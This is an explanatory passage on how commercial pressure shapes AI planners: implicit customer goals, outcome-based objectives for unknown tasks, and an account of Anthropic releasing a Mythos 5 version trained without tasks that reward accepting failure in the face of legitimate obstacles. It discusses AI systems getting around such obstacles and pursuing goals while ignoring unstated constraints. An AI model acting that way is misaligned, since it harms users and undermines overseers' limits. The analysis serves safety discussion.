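The incentive is stronger for a company that sells one general planner to many customers. Training a broad world model is expensive, so the company would want to reuse one model and let each customer supply a goal. Customers usually describe what they want and leave out what they take for granted. For example, someone who asks for lower energy bills doesn't add that the building should stay habitable. How the planner treats things the customer left out would depend on the terms the company built into the objective, and on whether customers could remove them.

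People also want machines to achieve things that nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer, an example Marklund and colleagues give. A developer can't train a machine to imitate steps that nobody knows, but can reward it for the result. This requires a broad search and an objective based on outcomes, the combination they warn about on the basis of their theorem. Developers could still add other terms to the objective, limit how hard the machine optimises, or have people approve each plan, though any of these can make it slower or less effective.

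Commercial pressure can also weaken a system's restraint without anyone intending to make it indifferent. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. On these tasks, Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The second version's training left out these tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.
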